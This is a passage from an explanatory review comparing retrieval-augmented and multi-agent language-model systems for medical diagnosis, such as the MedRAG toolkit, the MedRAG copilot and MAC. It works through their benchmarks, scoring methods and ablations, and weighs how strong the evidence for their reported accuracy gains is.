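# Retrieval-augmented and multi-agent language model systems for medical diagnosis: how they compare and where their gains come from

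## How language models are used and tested for diagnosis

Medical diagnosis is the process of working out which disease explains a patient's symptoms, history, examination and test results. Doctors usually keep a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings, and reorder it as new findings come in. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can produce such a list from a typed description of the patient.

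Many research groups have built diagnostic systems around a language model. Some systems look up medical texts or old patient records before they answer. Others run several copies of the model as a panel of "doctors", or let the model ask questions and order tests. The general-purpose model inside each system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is called the base model. Builders mostly report that the whole system diagnoses more accurately than the base model alone, but they disagree about why.

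### One patient, six designs

In an invented case, a 42-year-old man has felt tired for three months. He has lost six kilograms, he gets dizzy when he stands up, and his skin has darkened although he has stayed out of the sun. A blood test shows low sodium. The right answer is Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormones that maintain blood pressure and salt balance. A plausible wrong answer is haemochromatosis, a disease of iron overload that also causes tiredness and dark skin.

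In the simplest design, the base model receives this description and a request for the diagnosis. It returns a disease name, perhaps haemochromatosis, without showing any reasoning.

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by putting a few worked examples, with their reasoning, in the prompt. For the invented patient, the model might write that iron overload explains the skin changes but not the dizziness or the sodium level, and that failing adrenal glands explain all the findings, before it answers Addison's disease. Wei and colleagues note that the extra text also lets the model use more computation on a hard problem, but they leave open how faithfully the text reflects the computation that produced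 the answer. Newer "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o3, reason step by step before answering without needing a special prompt.

Self-consistency runs the chain of thought many times, with some randomness, and takes the most common answer. If ten runs on the invented patient gave Addison's disease six times, haemochromatosis three times and cancer once, the system would answer Addison's disease. The vote helps when wrong runs give different answers, but not when the model makes the same mistake in most of its runs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the method needs either a fixed set of possible answers or a way to tell whether two free-text answers agree. This is a problem in medicine because the same diagnosis can have several names. A simple count would treat "Addison's disease" and "primary adrenal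 insufficiency" as different answers.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step to a language model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which combined the knowledge stored in a trained model with an external memory the model could search. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MedRAG*, define the usual form in two steps. A retriever *R* finds the closest matches *d* to the patient description *q* in a collection *D*, so *d* = *R*(*q*, *D*). The language model *M* then generates an answer *A* from *q* and *d*, so *A* = *M*(*q*, *d*).

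Two unrelated systems are called MedRAG, and they would handle the invented patient, a tired man, quite differently. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older one, a toolkit for answering medical questions, together with a benchmark. The toolkit searches about 54 million snippets of text from PubMed abstracts, the clinical reference StatPearls, medical textbooks and Wikipedia. By default, it puts 32 snippets before the question and asks the language model for a chain of thought. For this patient, it might find passages that link dark skin and low sodium to the adrenal glands.

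Zhao and colleagues' system searches old patient records instead. It also uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked nodes, in four tiers: broad categories, subcategories, diseases, and the features of each disease. The system breaks the patient's description into features, matches them to the graph, and finds the subcategory of look-alike diseases that fits best. It then gives the base model the records of similar patients and the features that separate the look-alikes. In this case, those features might be darkened gums for Addison's disease and raised iron stores for haemochromatosis. Part of the graph comes from the records, but a language model generated many of the distinguishing features, so some of the "retrieved" knowledge originally came from a model. *A Smart Multimodal Healthcare Copilot with Powerful LLM Reasoning* (2025) presents a later version, also called MedRAG,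 that handles other kinds of input as well. From here on, "MedRAG toolkit" means the literature search of Xiong and colleagues, and "MedRAG copilot" means the patient-record system of Zhao and colleagues.

The remaining two designs use agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with a role, often with tools or the ability to request information, though use of the term varies considerably. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and counted a system as agentic based on what it did, such as planning, using tools, keeping a memory or revising its work, regardless of what its builders called it.

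In a panel, or multi-agent system, several model instances exchange messages before they settle on one answer. One instance might play a hormone specialist and argue for Addison's disease, while another plays a liver specialist and argues for haemochromatosis. The Multi-Agent Conversation framework (MAC), from *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025), adds a supervisor agent to a group of doctor agents. Often a single base model plays every part, so the agents have the same medical knowledge and differ only in their instructions and the parts of the conversation they receive.

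An agent that orders tests starts with less information than the other designs, which were given the sodium result. It might be told only that a 42-year-old man is tired and losing weight. It then has to ask about his skin, decide to check his sodium, and order the hormone test that confirms the diagnosis.

### Scoring an answer

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the system lists the correct disease first. Recall@*k*, also called top-*k* accuracy or hit@*k*, is the share in which the correct disease is among the first *k* diseases listed, so top-1 accuracy is the same as Recall@1. Some papers also report the median rank, which is the median position of the correct disease across all cases.

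Two systems can swap places when the measure changes. Suppose each of them lists three diseases for each of five patients:

| Patient | Rank of the correct disease, system A | Rank of the correct disease, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | not listed | 1 |
| 5 | not listed | 3 |
| **Top-1 accuracy** | **60%** | **40%** |
| **Recall@3** | **60%** | **100%** |

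System A has higher top-1 accuracy and a better median rank (1 against 2), even though it missed the diagnosis completely for two patients. System B has higher Recall@3, so it would suit a doctor who wants a reminder of what to rule out. A would suit someone who plans to act on the first answer alone, but that answer is wrong for two patients in five, which is too often to rely on.

A computer can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but free-text diagnoses have to be read. When there are thousands of them, another language model, called a model judge, usually grades them. In *DiagnosisArena*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each proposed diagnosis as identical to the reference diagnosis, relevant to it, or irrelevant.

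Other researchers give partial credit. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used a five-point scale written by physicians and counted a 4 or 5 as correct. The line between 3 and 4 depends on what a doctor would do next. If the reference is "autoimmune Addison's disease", "Addison's disease" would probably earn a 4 because the patient's care would stay much the same. "Adrenal failure caused by tuberculosis" would earn a 3 and count as an error, because it names the right organ but the wrong cause and would lead to months of the wrong drugs. Lowering the threshold by one point would raise the reported accuracy without any change in the system.

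It is still unclear how far to trust model judges. Physicians on Nori and colleagues' team regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, mostly because they thought it too strict. *Graph of States* (2026), however, describes a judge that scored ten diagnostic cases five times each and gave inconsistent scores on four. The paper also reports that judges favour longer answers, so a panel that gives long answers could gain points for length when compared with a single model that replies briefly.

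### Exam questions, written cases and simulated patients

Researchers test these systems in three main ways, and a high score means something different in each.

Language models were first tested for diagnosis on exam questions. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It has 12,723 questions in English, each with four options. Many of them ask for a single fact, or describe a patient and then ask about the best treatment, the next examination or the underlying mechanism rather than the disease. In one published example, a man has weakness on one side of his body and the correct option is a mutation in a gene called SOD1, so the candidate has to recognise the nerve disease ALS and then recall its genetics.

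Multiple-choice questions are plentiful and easy to mark, so they are good for measuring medical knowledge. They are a weak guide to diagnosis because the four options supply much of the differential diagnosis, and guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right. Xiong and colleagues hid the options from the search step of the MedRAG toolkit, although the model still chooses among them at the end. Their benchmark of 7,663 questions also mixes exam items with questions about research findings, so its average score covers much more than diagnosis. Older collections are also becoming less useful for comparing systems. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) calls one well-known suite "mostly saturated" because the leading models have largely mastered it.

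In tests that use complete written cases, the system reads all the information provided about a patient and writes its own diagnosis or list of diagnoses instead of choosing from options. For the main diagnostic task in *RareBench* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 2,185 cases of 421 rare diseases. Some cases are full hospital records, and others only list symptoms and signs. The model has to name the ten most likely diseases. Zhu and colleagues built DiagnosisArena from 1,113 case reports in ten leading medical journals. Each case contains the history, physical examination and test results, and the model proposes five diagnoses.

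This is a much better test of reasoning from evidence to a disease, but it still leaves out a large part of a doctor's job. Somebody has already decided what to ask and which tests to run, and the write-up contains the results that turned out to matter. The choice of cases also affects the scores. Journals publish unusual cases, and Zhu and colleagues kept the benchmark hard by removing every case that GPT-4o or either of two other models solved in two attempts. This is reasonable for finding the limits of new models, but it puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, and its score on the remaining cases doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary patients.

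Simulated encounters test sequential diagnosis, in which the system chooses its questions and tests before it commits to an answer. Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into such encounters. The system starts with two or three sentences about the case. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. For example, the system must name a particular blood test rather than request "blood work". The researchers also add up the price of the tests and charge $300 for each visit, so ordering more tests raises the total cost. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents for the patient and the test results.

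Some diagnostic errors appear only in simulated encounters, not in tests that give the model a complete case. Nori and colleagues list settling on a diagnosis too early, sticking with a first guess, and ordering tests indiscriminately.

The test's weakness is that it is a simulation. In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "not available" when the original article did not report a test, and the system could infer from this that it was on the wrong track. The researchers then had the gatekeeper generate a plausible result that fit the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and found none that gave the diagnosis away. Still, the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis when it invents a result, and real laboratories probably produce misleading results more often than a model that fits its results to the case. Real patients also forget things and contradict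 themselves.

Researchers can use the same case in both forms to see how much harder diagnosis is when the model has to ask for information. *Graph of States*, for example, recasts DiagnosisArena as an interactive task. None of these tests involves a patient whose care depends on the answer. Fan and colleagues found that research on medical agents relies mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert reviews.

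### Four explanations for the reported gains

When a system beats its own base model, there are four main candidates for the cause:

- **Retrieved knowledge:** the base model lacks some medical facts or gets them wrong, and the search supplies them.
- **Deliberation between agents:** model instances with different roles catch one another's mistakes and raise diseases that a single instance would have missed.
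- **Access to information and tools:** the system obtains findings about the patient, or uses tools, that a model answering in one go never has.
- **The base model plus extra computation:** most of the accuracy comes from the base model, and the rest comes from running it longer or more often, which a simpler method could do just as well.

A system can change several things at once. For example, a panel of agents that can search the literature changes the available knowledge, the discussion and the amount of computation, so we cannot tell from its total score which change helped.

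Researchers separate the causes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the change in score. Wei and colleagues used one to test whether chain of thought, or written reasoning, helps with arithmetic problems only because it gives the model more computation. They had the model print a row of dots in place of the key equation before it answered. This did no better than answering directly, which suggests that the extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

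Testing the fourth explanation also requires a compute-matched comparison, in which each method may use about the same number of model calls or the same amount of text. If four doctor agents and a supervisor each speak three times about the tired man, they make fifteen calls to the base model. A fair comparison would give the same base model fifteen independent attempts and take a majority vote.

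## The case for retrieved medical knowledge

The basic argument for retrieval is that a search could put a fact the model never learned into the prompt. Asking the model the same question fifteen times and taking the majority answer cannot supply that fact. If nothing in its training linked darkening of the skin to failing adrenal glands, most of the fifteen answers will miss Addison's disease, so the majority answer will be wrong.

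A model can also have the facts and still confuse two diseases that share most of their symptoms. Retrieving more text about either disease may not help much, because most of a textbook's description of one also fits the other. The model needs the few findings that distinguish them. Xiong and colleagues built the MedRAG toolkit to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, while Zhao and colleagues built the MedRAG copilot mainly to distinguish similar diseases, so the two systems test different parts of the argument for retrieval.

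### Searching the medical literature

The toolkit's collection comes mostly from PubMed, which supplies 23.9 million research abstracts, and Wikipedia, which supplies 29.9 million snippets. StatPearls and 18 medical textbooks, the sources closest to what a doctor might consult at work, together supply about 427,000 snippets, less than 1% of the total.

Four retrievers search this collection. BM25 looks for words that the question and the snippet share, and gives rare words more weight. The other three (Contriever, SPECTER and MedCPT) turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for snippets whose embeddings are close to the question's. MedCPT, which was trained on PubMed search logs, performed best on average.

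The toolkit then merges the four rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. A snippet at rank *r* in one retriever's list scores 1/(*c* + *r*), where *c* is a constant, and the toolkit adds up the snippet's scores across the lists. With *c* = 60, a common choice, a snippet that one retriever ranks first and the others miss scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A snippet that all four rank tenth scores 4/70, or about 0.057. Fusion therefore favours snippets that several retrievers rank fairly high over a snippet that only one ranks first.

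Xiong and colleagues tested the toolkit on their benchmark, MIRAGE, which combines five older question sets. Three of them, MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of the general test MMLU, contain exam questions. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain questions about research findings. The changes below are relative to the same model using chain of thought without retrieval. They are in percentage points, averaged over the sets in each group.

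| Base model | Average without retrieval | Average with retrieval | Change on the exam sets | Change on the research sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.4% | 80.0% | −2.2 | +19.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 71.6% | +2.3 | +23.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.4% | 69.5% | −0.7 | +21.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2% | 53.4% | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| Meditron 70B | 57.0% | 60.2% | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 52.4% | 52.9% | +0.1 | +1.2 |

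Retrieval raises every model's average score, and GPT-3.5 with retrieval scores nearly as high as GPT-4 without it. But almost all of the improvement comes from the research questions, which make up only 15% of the benchmark but account for 40% of the average because each of the five question sets counts equally.

The research questions are also unusually well suited to retrieval. Each PubMedQA question comes from a particular paper. The benchmark leaves that paper's abstract out of the question, but the abstract is still in PubMed, and the search returned it as the top result for 79.6% of the questions. With retrieval, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39.6%, barely better than guessing among three options, to 70.6%. Retrieval clearly works when one document holds the answer and the search can find it, but a patient's case seldom meets those conditions.

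GPT-4 did worse with retrieval on all three sets of exam questions. Two of the drops are small enough that they could be due to chance. The third, from 69.9% to 66.7% on MedMCQA, probably isn't, since that set has more than 4,000 questions. GPT-3.5 gained between 1.6 and 2.8 points on each exam set, as one would expect if the weaker model had more gaps in its knowledge.

Extra text can also lower accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues varied the number of snippets given to GPT-3.5, it tended to score lower on exam questions with eight or fewer snippets than with none. Accuracy rose as the number increased to 32 and could fall beyond that. On the research questions, accuracy was lowest when the useful snippet was in the middle of the retrieved text. Thirty-two snippets of average length come to roughly 7,000 tokens (pieces of words), more than Llama 2, Meditron or PMC-LLaMA could process at once,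 which may be why those three gained least overall.

The researchers could not check whether the snippets retrieved for exam questions were useful, because the question sets don't label the right passage. Medical experts have since audited this kind of retrieval directly.

Training can fill the same gaps. Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with further training on medical text, averaged 57.0% without retrieval, compared with 53.4% for Llama 2 with retrieval. This supports the view that missing knowledge was part of the problem, at least for the models of 2023, but it also suggests that retrieval is not always the best way to supply that knowledge. Newer models' training data includes much more medical text than Llama 2's did.

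More recent tests still report gains. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* describes a system that retrieves images of document pages and refines its search over up to three rounds. With the same Qwen model throughout, retrieval raised the average score on four question sets by 5.8 points. One set is PubMedQA, so the average again mixes exam questions with research questions, and the extra rounds of reasoning may account for part of the gain. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese that is unrelated to either MedRAG, reports that retrieval helped in all four of its task groups and that larger models benefited more. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on the toolkit's exam questions.

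Gaps in a model's knowledge should matter most for rare diseases, which appear least often in training text. DeepRare, an agent system for diagnosing these diseases, has several functions, including literature search.

### Relevant facts and deciding facts

A search engine looks for text that resembles the question, which can support several of the answers. For the tired man with dark skin, a passage about tiredness and weight loss would be highly relevant but would not show which answer is correct.

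In *Decisions by Discrimination*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) make this complaint precise. Let *s*(*e*, *o*) be how strongly a piece of evidence *e* supports an answer *o*. The evidence is useful for choosing answer *o*₁ if *s*(*e*, *o*₁) is larger than *s*(*e*, *o*) for every other answer *o* on offer. Darkened gums pass this test for Addison's disease, but tiredness fails because haemochromatosis causes it too.

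Nobody can compute *s* directly from a textbook, so the system approximates it. A helper model picks the key findings out of the case, and the system looks for textbook passages that mention both a finding and one of the answers. The helper then writes a short note for each answer on what would distinguish it from the others, and the model under test receives the notes along with the question. The notes are about 85% shorter than the retrieved text.

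Across five open models, adding the notes to chain of thought raised average accuracy from 71.6% to 75.5% on MedQA. Average accuracy also rose from 55.7% to 61.2% on MedBullets, another set of exam-style questions, and from 17.9% to 20.4% on the much harder MedXpertQA.

The helper was GPT-5 mini, which probably has more medical knowledge than the models it was helping and could use that knowledge when the textbooks had nothing relevant. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this by never showing the helper the whole question at once. They also found that the notes worked better than either general hints from a proprietary model or the raw textbook passages, so help from a stronger model is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

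### How the copilot works

The MedRAG copilot applies the same idea to patients. One of its examples is a 47-year-old who has trouble walking and pain that runs from the right lower back into the buttock and down the leg. Both sciatica (pain along the nerve that runs down the leg) and lumbar canal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back) would explain this, but sitting tends to ease the pain of stenosis and worsen sciatica.

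Before it sees any patient, the copilot builds its knowledge graph from a hospital's old records:

1. Doctors write the same diagnosis in different ways, so the system groups the variants and keeps the most common name. These names form the disease tier.
2. A language model proposes headings for diseases with similar symptoms, then broader headings above those. A clustering algorithm places each disease under them. Standard disease classifications would not do here, because they don't group diseases by how alike they look.
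3. The system splits the descriptions in the records into single features, such as a symptom, a location or an activity the patient can't manage, and links each to its disease.
4. A language model adds further features that help to distinguish each disease from its neighbours.

When a new patient arrives, the copilot splits the description *q* into features in the same way. It compares each feature's embedding with those of the features from the records and keeps the closest few matches that meet a set similarity threshold. Without the threshold, an odd remark by the patient would always match something.

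Each matched feature then counts as a vote for the subcategory with the shortest path up the graph from it, and the system picks the subcategory with the most votes. Suppose the back-pain description yields three features and the system looks for the two closest matches to each. If one of the six matches falls below the threshold, five votes remain. Four might go to a subcategory of lower-back disorders and one to hip disorders. The copilot would then collect the diseases under lower-back disorders, along with the distinguishing features that the language model wrote for them. This part of the prompt would leave out the hip disorders, so if the vote picked the wrong subcategory, the prompt would compare the wrong diseases here.

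Separately, the copilot searches the database for the past patients most like this one. The later version, *A Smart Multimodal Healthcare Copilot with Powerful LLM Reasoning*, retrieves the three records whose embeddings are closest. The copilot then produces its output as *A* = *M*(*q*, *d*, *K*, *p*), where *M* is the base model, *q* is the description, *d* is the retrieved records, *K* is the set of facts from the graph and *p* is a prompt that tells the model to reason through the differences. Ordinary retrieval would give the model only *q* and *d*. The output includes a diagnosis, suggested treatment and, when the description lacks enough detail, questions to ask the patient.

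To choose those questions, the copilot gives each feature in the graph a discriminability score:

σ = (*n* − 1) / degree

Here *n* is the number of features and the degree is the number of links a feature has. In a hypothetical graph with 301 features, "pain in the lumbar region" might link to 15 diseases and score 300/15 = 20. "Pain worse while walking" might link to only two and score 300/2 = 150, so the copilot would ask about walking first. The score affects only the follow-up questions, not the vote or the diagnosis. It is a rough guide because it measures how few diseases a feature is linked to and ignores how many patients with those diseases have it, so a peculiarity that only one past patient mentioned would get the top score.

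Zhao and colleagues tested the copilot's questions by hiding a patient's highest-scoring features. The copilot named the right disease in 66.0% of cases when it had these features and in 52.8% when all of them were hidden, so they matter to the diagnosis. The test did not compare the copilot's questions with randomly chosen ones or with those a doctor would have asked.

### What the copilot gained

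The copilot's main test used the Chronic Pain Diagnostic Dataset, which covers 551 patients and 33 diagnoses from Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore. Zhao and colleagues put nine tenths of the patients in the searchable database and tested the copilot on the rest. It correctly named the specific disease in 66.04% of cases. The best of six other retrieval methods reached 54.72%. That method was one of the simplest, searching once and adding what it finds to the prompt.

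The second test used DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases. The copilot scored 68.01%. The runner-up this time, at 66.78%, was a method that searches again every few words as it writes. It beat the copilot at naming the broad category of disease.

The researchers also ran the pain test with seven base models, with and without the graph. The version without the graph still retrieves similar patients, so the difference measures the effect of the graph and its prompt, not of retrieval as a whole.

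| Base model | Specific disease, without graph | Specific disease, with graph | Broad category, without graph | Broad category, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22.34% | 63.46% | 60.38% | 84.62% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.62% | 64.29% | 66.04% | 80.36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.40% | 66.04% | 75.47% | 79.25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.60% | 71.70% | 86.79% | 86.79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.28% | 50.57% | 83.02% | 70.56% |
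| GPT-4o-mini | 56.60% | 60.38% | 88.68% | 85.85% |
| GPT-4o | 60.38% | 73.23% | 90.57% | 91.87% |

All seven models got better at naming the specific disease when they used the graph, which is the paper's best evidence that the graph helps. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the graph beat GPT-4o without it. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini got worse at naming the broad category, GPT-3.5 by more than 12 points. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small models struggle with such fine detail, though the Llama model did not. Doctors might not want this trade-off, since a wrong category can send a patient to the wrong specialist.

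In the later version, doctors can let the system listen to the consultation instead of typing. Accuracy with GPT-4o fell from 73.2% to 70.6%. Four doctors rated the copilot higher than plain GPT-4o on every criterion, but they looked at only three cases.

### How strong is the evidence?

The pain results come from very few patients. The appendix gives the split but not the exact size of the test set, which should be about 55, one tenth of 551. The reported scores suggest it was 53, since 66.04% is 35 out of 53 and 54.72% is 29 out of 53. The copilot's lead therefore appears to be six patients. With 53 patients, a score of 66% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 77%. The lead may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

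The methods also don't all seem to have been tested on the same patients. One other baseline's scores also fit 53 cases, but those of the remaining four fit 31, 47, 51 and 55. Some methods may have failed to return a usable answer for some patients, and the researchers may have left those cases out, but the paper does not explain the differences. The comparison by base model has the same problem, with Mixtral's scores with the graph fitting 52 patients and Qwen's fitting 56. If any dropped cases were harder or easier than average, the ranking could change, because only a few patients separate several of these methods.

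The marking was also lenient when the hospital's doctors had recorded a type of pain instead of a disease, because any disease associated with that type of pain counted as correct.

The *DDXPlus* dataset (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.3 million artificial patients, generated from a commercial knowledge base and limited to diseases linked to cough, sore throat or breathing problems. For each patient, a program drew an age, a sex and a disease, and then drew most of the symptoms independently of one another, although real symptoms tend to occur together. The researchers raised the frequency of very rare diseases so that they would appear in the data. They also discarded every patient whose true disease was missing from the list produced by an existing rule-based diagnostic program, which removed some of the patients with the most misleading symptoms.

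For each disease, Zhao and colleagues used 240 of these patients as searchable records and 30 as test cases, for a total of 1,470 test cases. The copilot's lead of 1.23 points equals about 18 patients. Chance alone would move each score by about that much, so the graph has no clear advantage over the best competing method on this dataset.

The absolute score of 68% is not impressive either. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two small specialised models on the full dataset, and these named the right disease first in 97% and 99% of cases, even though they had to ask for most of the symptoms themselves. Comparing them with the copilot isn't fair, because they learned from about a million training patients, but their accuracy shows how regular the synthetic patients are. General models without retrieval can also do well on similar cases. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual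 Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 87% for GPT-4o on a mixture of cases that includes DDXPlus patients. The set-up differs too much for a direct comparison, but language models can clearly score above 68% on such cases.

Both tests also limit the copilot to the diagnoses in the graph's disease tier, which contains only diseases found in the database. Clinics see patients with other diseases, and the tests do not show how the copilot would handle them.

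The graph and the retrieved records come from one database, and the test patients come from the same source. All three therefore reflect one hospital's patients and its doctors' vocabulary or, in DDXPlus, one set of rules for generating patients, so finding three similar patients and copying their most common diagnosis might already work quite well. Zhao and colleagues do not report that baseline, so we can't tell how much the language model adds to the lookup.

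### Which part of retrieval helps?

In the copilot's ablation, run on Llama 3.1 8B with the pain patients, Zhao and colleagues replaced the similar records with randomly chosen ones. Accuracy fell, so relevance matters, but it was still higher than with no records at all. This complicates the case for retrieval, because random records should not have helped if records worked only by supplying relevant facts. Any patient record also shows the model what a diagnosis looks like in this hospital, how specific it should be, and which diseases to consider.

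In *DynamicDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a better control. They gave five models videos of 71 neurological patients. For each patient, the system searched the literature for possible causes of the visible sign and added them to the model's own list. The model then questioned the patient and ordered tests. The true cause appeared in 62–65% of the combined lists, compared with 7–10% of the models' own lists, but accuracy clearly rose for only two of the five models.

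The researchers then swapped in an equally long list of causes retrieved for a different kind of patient, and much of the improvement remained. Only one model gained from the retrieved content itself, so a good part of the benefit seems to have come from giving the models a longer list of possible causes. A comparison between retrieval and no retrieval therefore can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of having more possibilities in the prompt.

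Much of the copilot's useful knowledge came from features written by a language model rather than from the records. Removing these features, which Zhao and colleagues call augmented features, cut accuracy on the pain data from 67.9% to 49.1%. When the base model is small, they may simply be giving it knowledge from a larger model.

That explanation fits GPT-4o less well. In the later version of the copilot, GPT-4o itself writes the distinguishing features, and the graph still raised accuracy from 60.4% to 73.2% with GPT-4o as the base model. Part of that gain may come from how the graph organises the hospital's own diagnoses. But if GPT-4o could write down the features that separate stenosis from sciatica, it already had those facts when it diagnosed the patients without the graph. It had failed to apply them to the case, and a prompt that set the similar conditions side by side helped it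 do so.

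## The case for discussion between model doctors

When a model has the right facts but fails to apply them, as GPT-4o seems to have done, a second reader of the case might notice the mistake. Hospitals rely on this in multidisciplinary team meetings, where specialists such as a surgeon, a radiologist and a pathologist review one patient's case together and point out what the others have missed. Many panel systems imitate these meetings, and their builders hope for the same benefit.

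The evidence from real hospitals is encouraging but mixed. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on team meetings, much of it from cancer care. Discussion often changes a patient's treatment, but the size of the effect varies widely between studies and depends on how complete the information is, who attends and how busy they are. A changed plan isn't always better, and a team can agree on the wrong answer. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which physicians' pooled diagnoses were more accurate than individual ones, and larger groups did better. But pooling doesn't require discussion, since the physicians could all answer separately.

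The comparison with hospitals also has a weakness, because the agents in a panel are often copies of one model reading the same text, whereas a surgeon and a pathologist have different training and may have examined different things.

### How MAC runs a discussion

The original MAC study, *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models*, got its best results from four doctor agents and a supervisor, all running on GPT-4. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, later rebuilt the framework with three doctors and found that a mixture of models from different companies did better than copies of one model. In their account, a discussion goes like this:

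1. The supervisor opens the discussion of the case.
2. The doctors speak in a fixed order. Each one reads the whole conversation so far, including the supervisor's latest feedback, and then proposes or revises a ranked list of diagnoses with brief reasons.
3. The supervisor comments on the lists, challenges diagnoses that look weak and pushes the doctors towards agreement.
4. The discussion ends when the supervisor judges that the list has settled, or after 13 turns, a limit that Yuan and colleagues took from the original.
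5. The supervisor's last message contains the panel's answer.

If a turn means one message, a panel of five completes two full rounds and part of a third in 13 turns. Yuan and colleagues wrote their own prompts, instructing the supervisor to continue the discussion while any disagreement remains.

For the tired man with dark skin, the first doctor might rank haemochromatosis first. The second might object that iron overload does not explain the low sodium, and move Addison's disease up. If the fourth doctor still preferred haemochromatosis, the supervisor could ask it to explain the dizziness before the next round.

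The speaking order could affect the outcome, because only the first doctor sees the case without another doctor's opinion. An early suggestion, good or bad, can spread quickly through the panel.

### MAC's results on 302 rare diseases

MAC's developers tested it on 302 cases of rare disease. They drew the diseases from Orphanet, a European database, and weighted the sample so that the largest of its 33 categories would not dominate. They then found a published report of a real patient with each disease.

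Each case comes in two versions. The first-visit version gives the patient's age and sex, history, physical examination and initial test results (Almasoud, 2026). The full-information version adds the results of later investigations, such as biopsies and genetic tests. Almasoud's paper, *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, is a re-test with GPT-5.1 in which the best panel barely beat a single agent.

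The systems had to name the most likely diagnosis, list other possible ones and, at the first visit, recommend further tests. Physicians scored the answers without knowing which system had written them. They counted the most likely diagnosis as correct only if it named the exact disease, and the list as correct if it included that disease.

Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, report how often each system's most likely diagnosis was correct:

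| System | First visit | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.23% | 29.36% |
| GPT-4 | 19.65% | 37.86% |
| MAC, running on GPT-4 | 34.11% | 53.86% |

MAC also did better than GPT-4 alone on the other first-visit measures. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right disease in 48.12% of cases, compared with 34.55% for GPT-4. The physicians rated 78.26% of its test recommendations as helpful, compared with 58.17%.

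These are large gains, although MAC's first choice was still wrong for about two in three patients at the first visit. Full test results helped GPT-4 slightly more than the panel did. GPT-4 alone scored 37.86% with them, while MAC scored 34.11% without them.

MAC's developers also compared it with three ways of getting more out of a single model. One of these, self-refine, has the model criticise its own answer and then revise it, usually more than once. The first-visit scores were much closer this time:

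| Method | What it adds to a plain prompt | Most likely diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | Nothing | 19.65% |
| Chain of thought | Written reasoning | 27.81% |
| Self-refine | Criticism and revision by the same model | 32.01% |
| Self-consistency | Several separate attempts and a vote | 32.45% |
| MAC | Several agents that read and criticise one another's answers, and a supervisor | 34.11% |

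If the single-model methods also ran on GPT-4, as seems likely, self-consistency gained 12.8 points over the plain prompt, compared with MAC's 14.5. MAC's remaining lead amounts to five patients out of 302. If the two methods disagreed about 25 patients, for example, MAC might have been right about 15 and self-consistency about 10. Twenty-five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about four times in ten, so a lead of this size could easily be luck.

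The methods also used very different amounts of text. Spieser and colleagues put MAC at more than 6,000 tokens, compared with 118 for the plain prompt. A reply of 118 tokens is only a few sentences long and leaves little room for reasoning, so much of MAC's gain over plain GPT-4 may come from writing out more reasoning. MAC also produced more tokens than chain of thought, self-refine or self-consistency, so none of these comparisons matched compute.

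### MedAgents: separate analyses, then a vote

*MedAgents*, by Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023), is older than MAC, and its developers believed it was the first multi-agent framework for medicine. It answers multiple-choice questions. Its experts first work separately, then communicate through a written report rather than a shared conversation.

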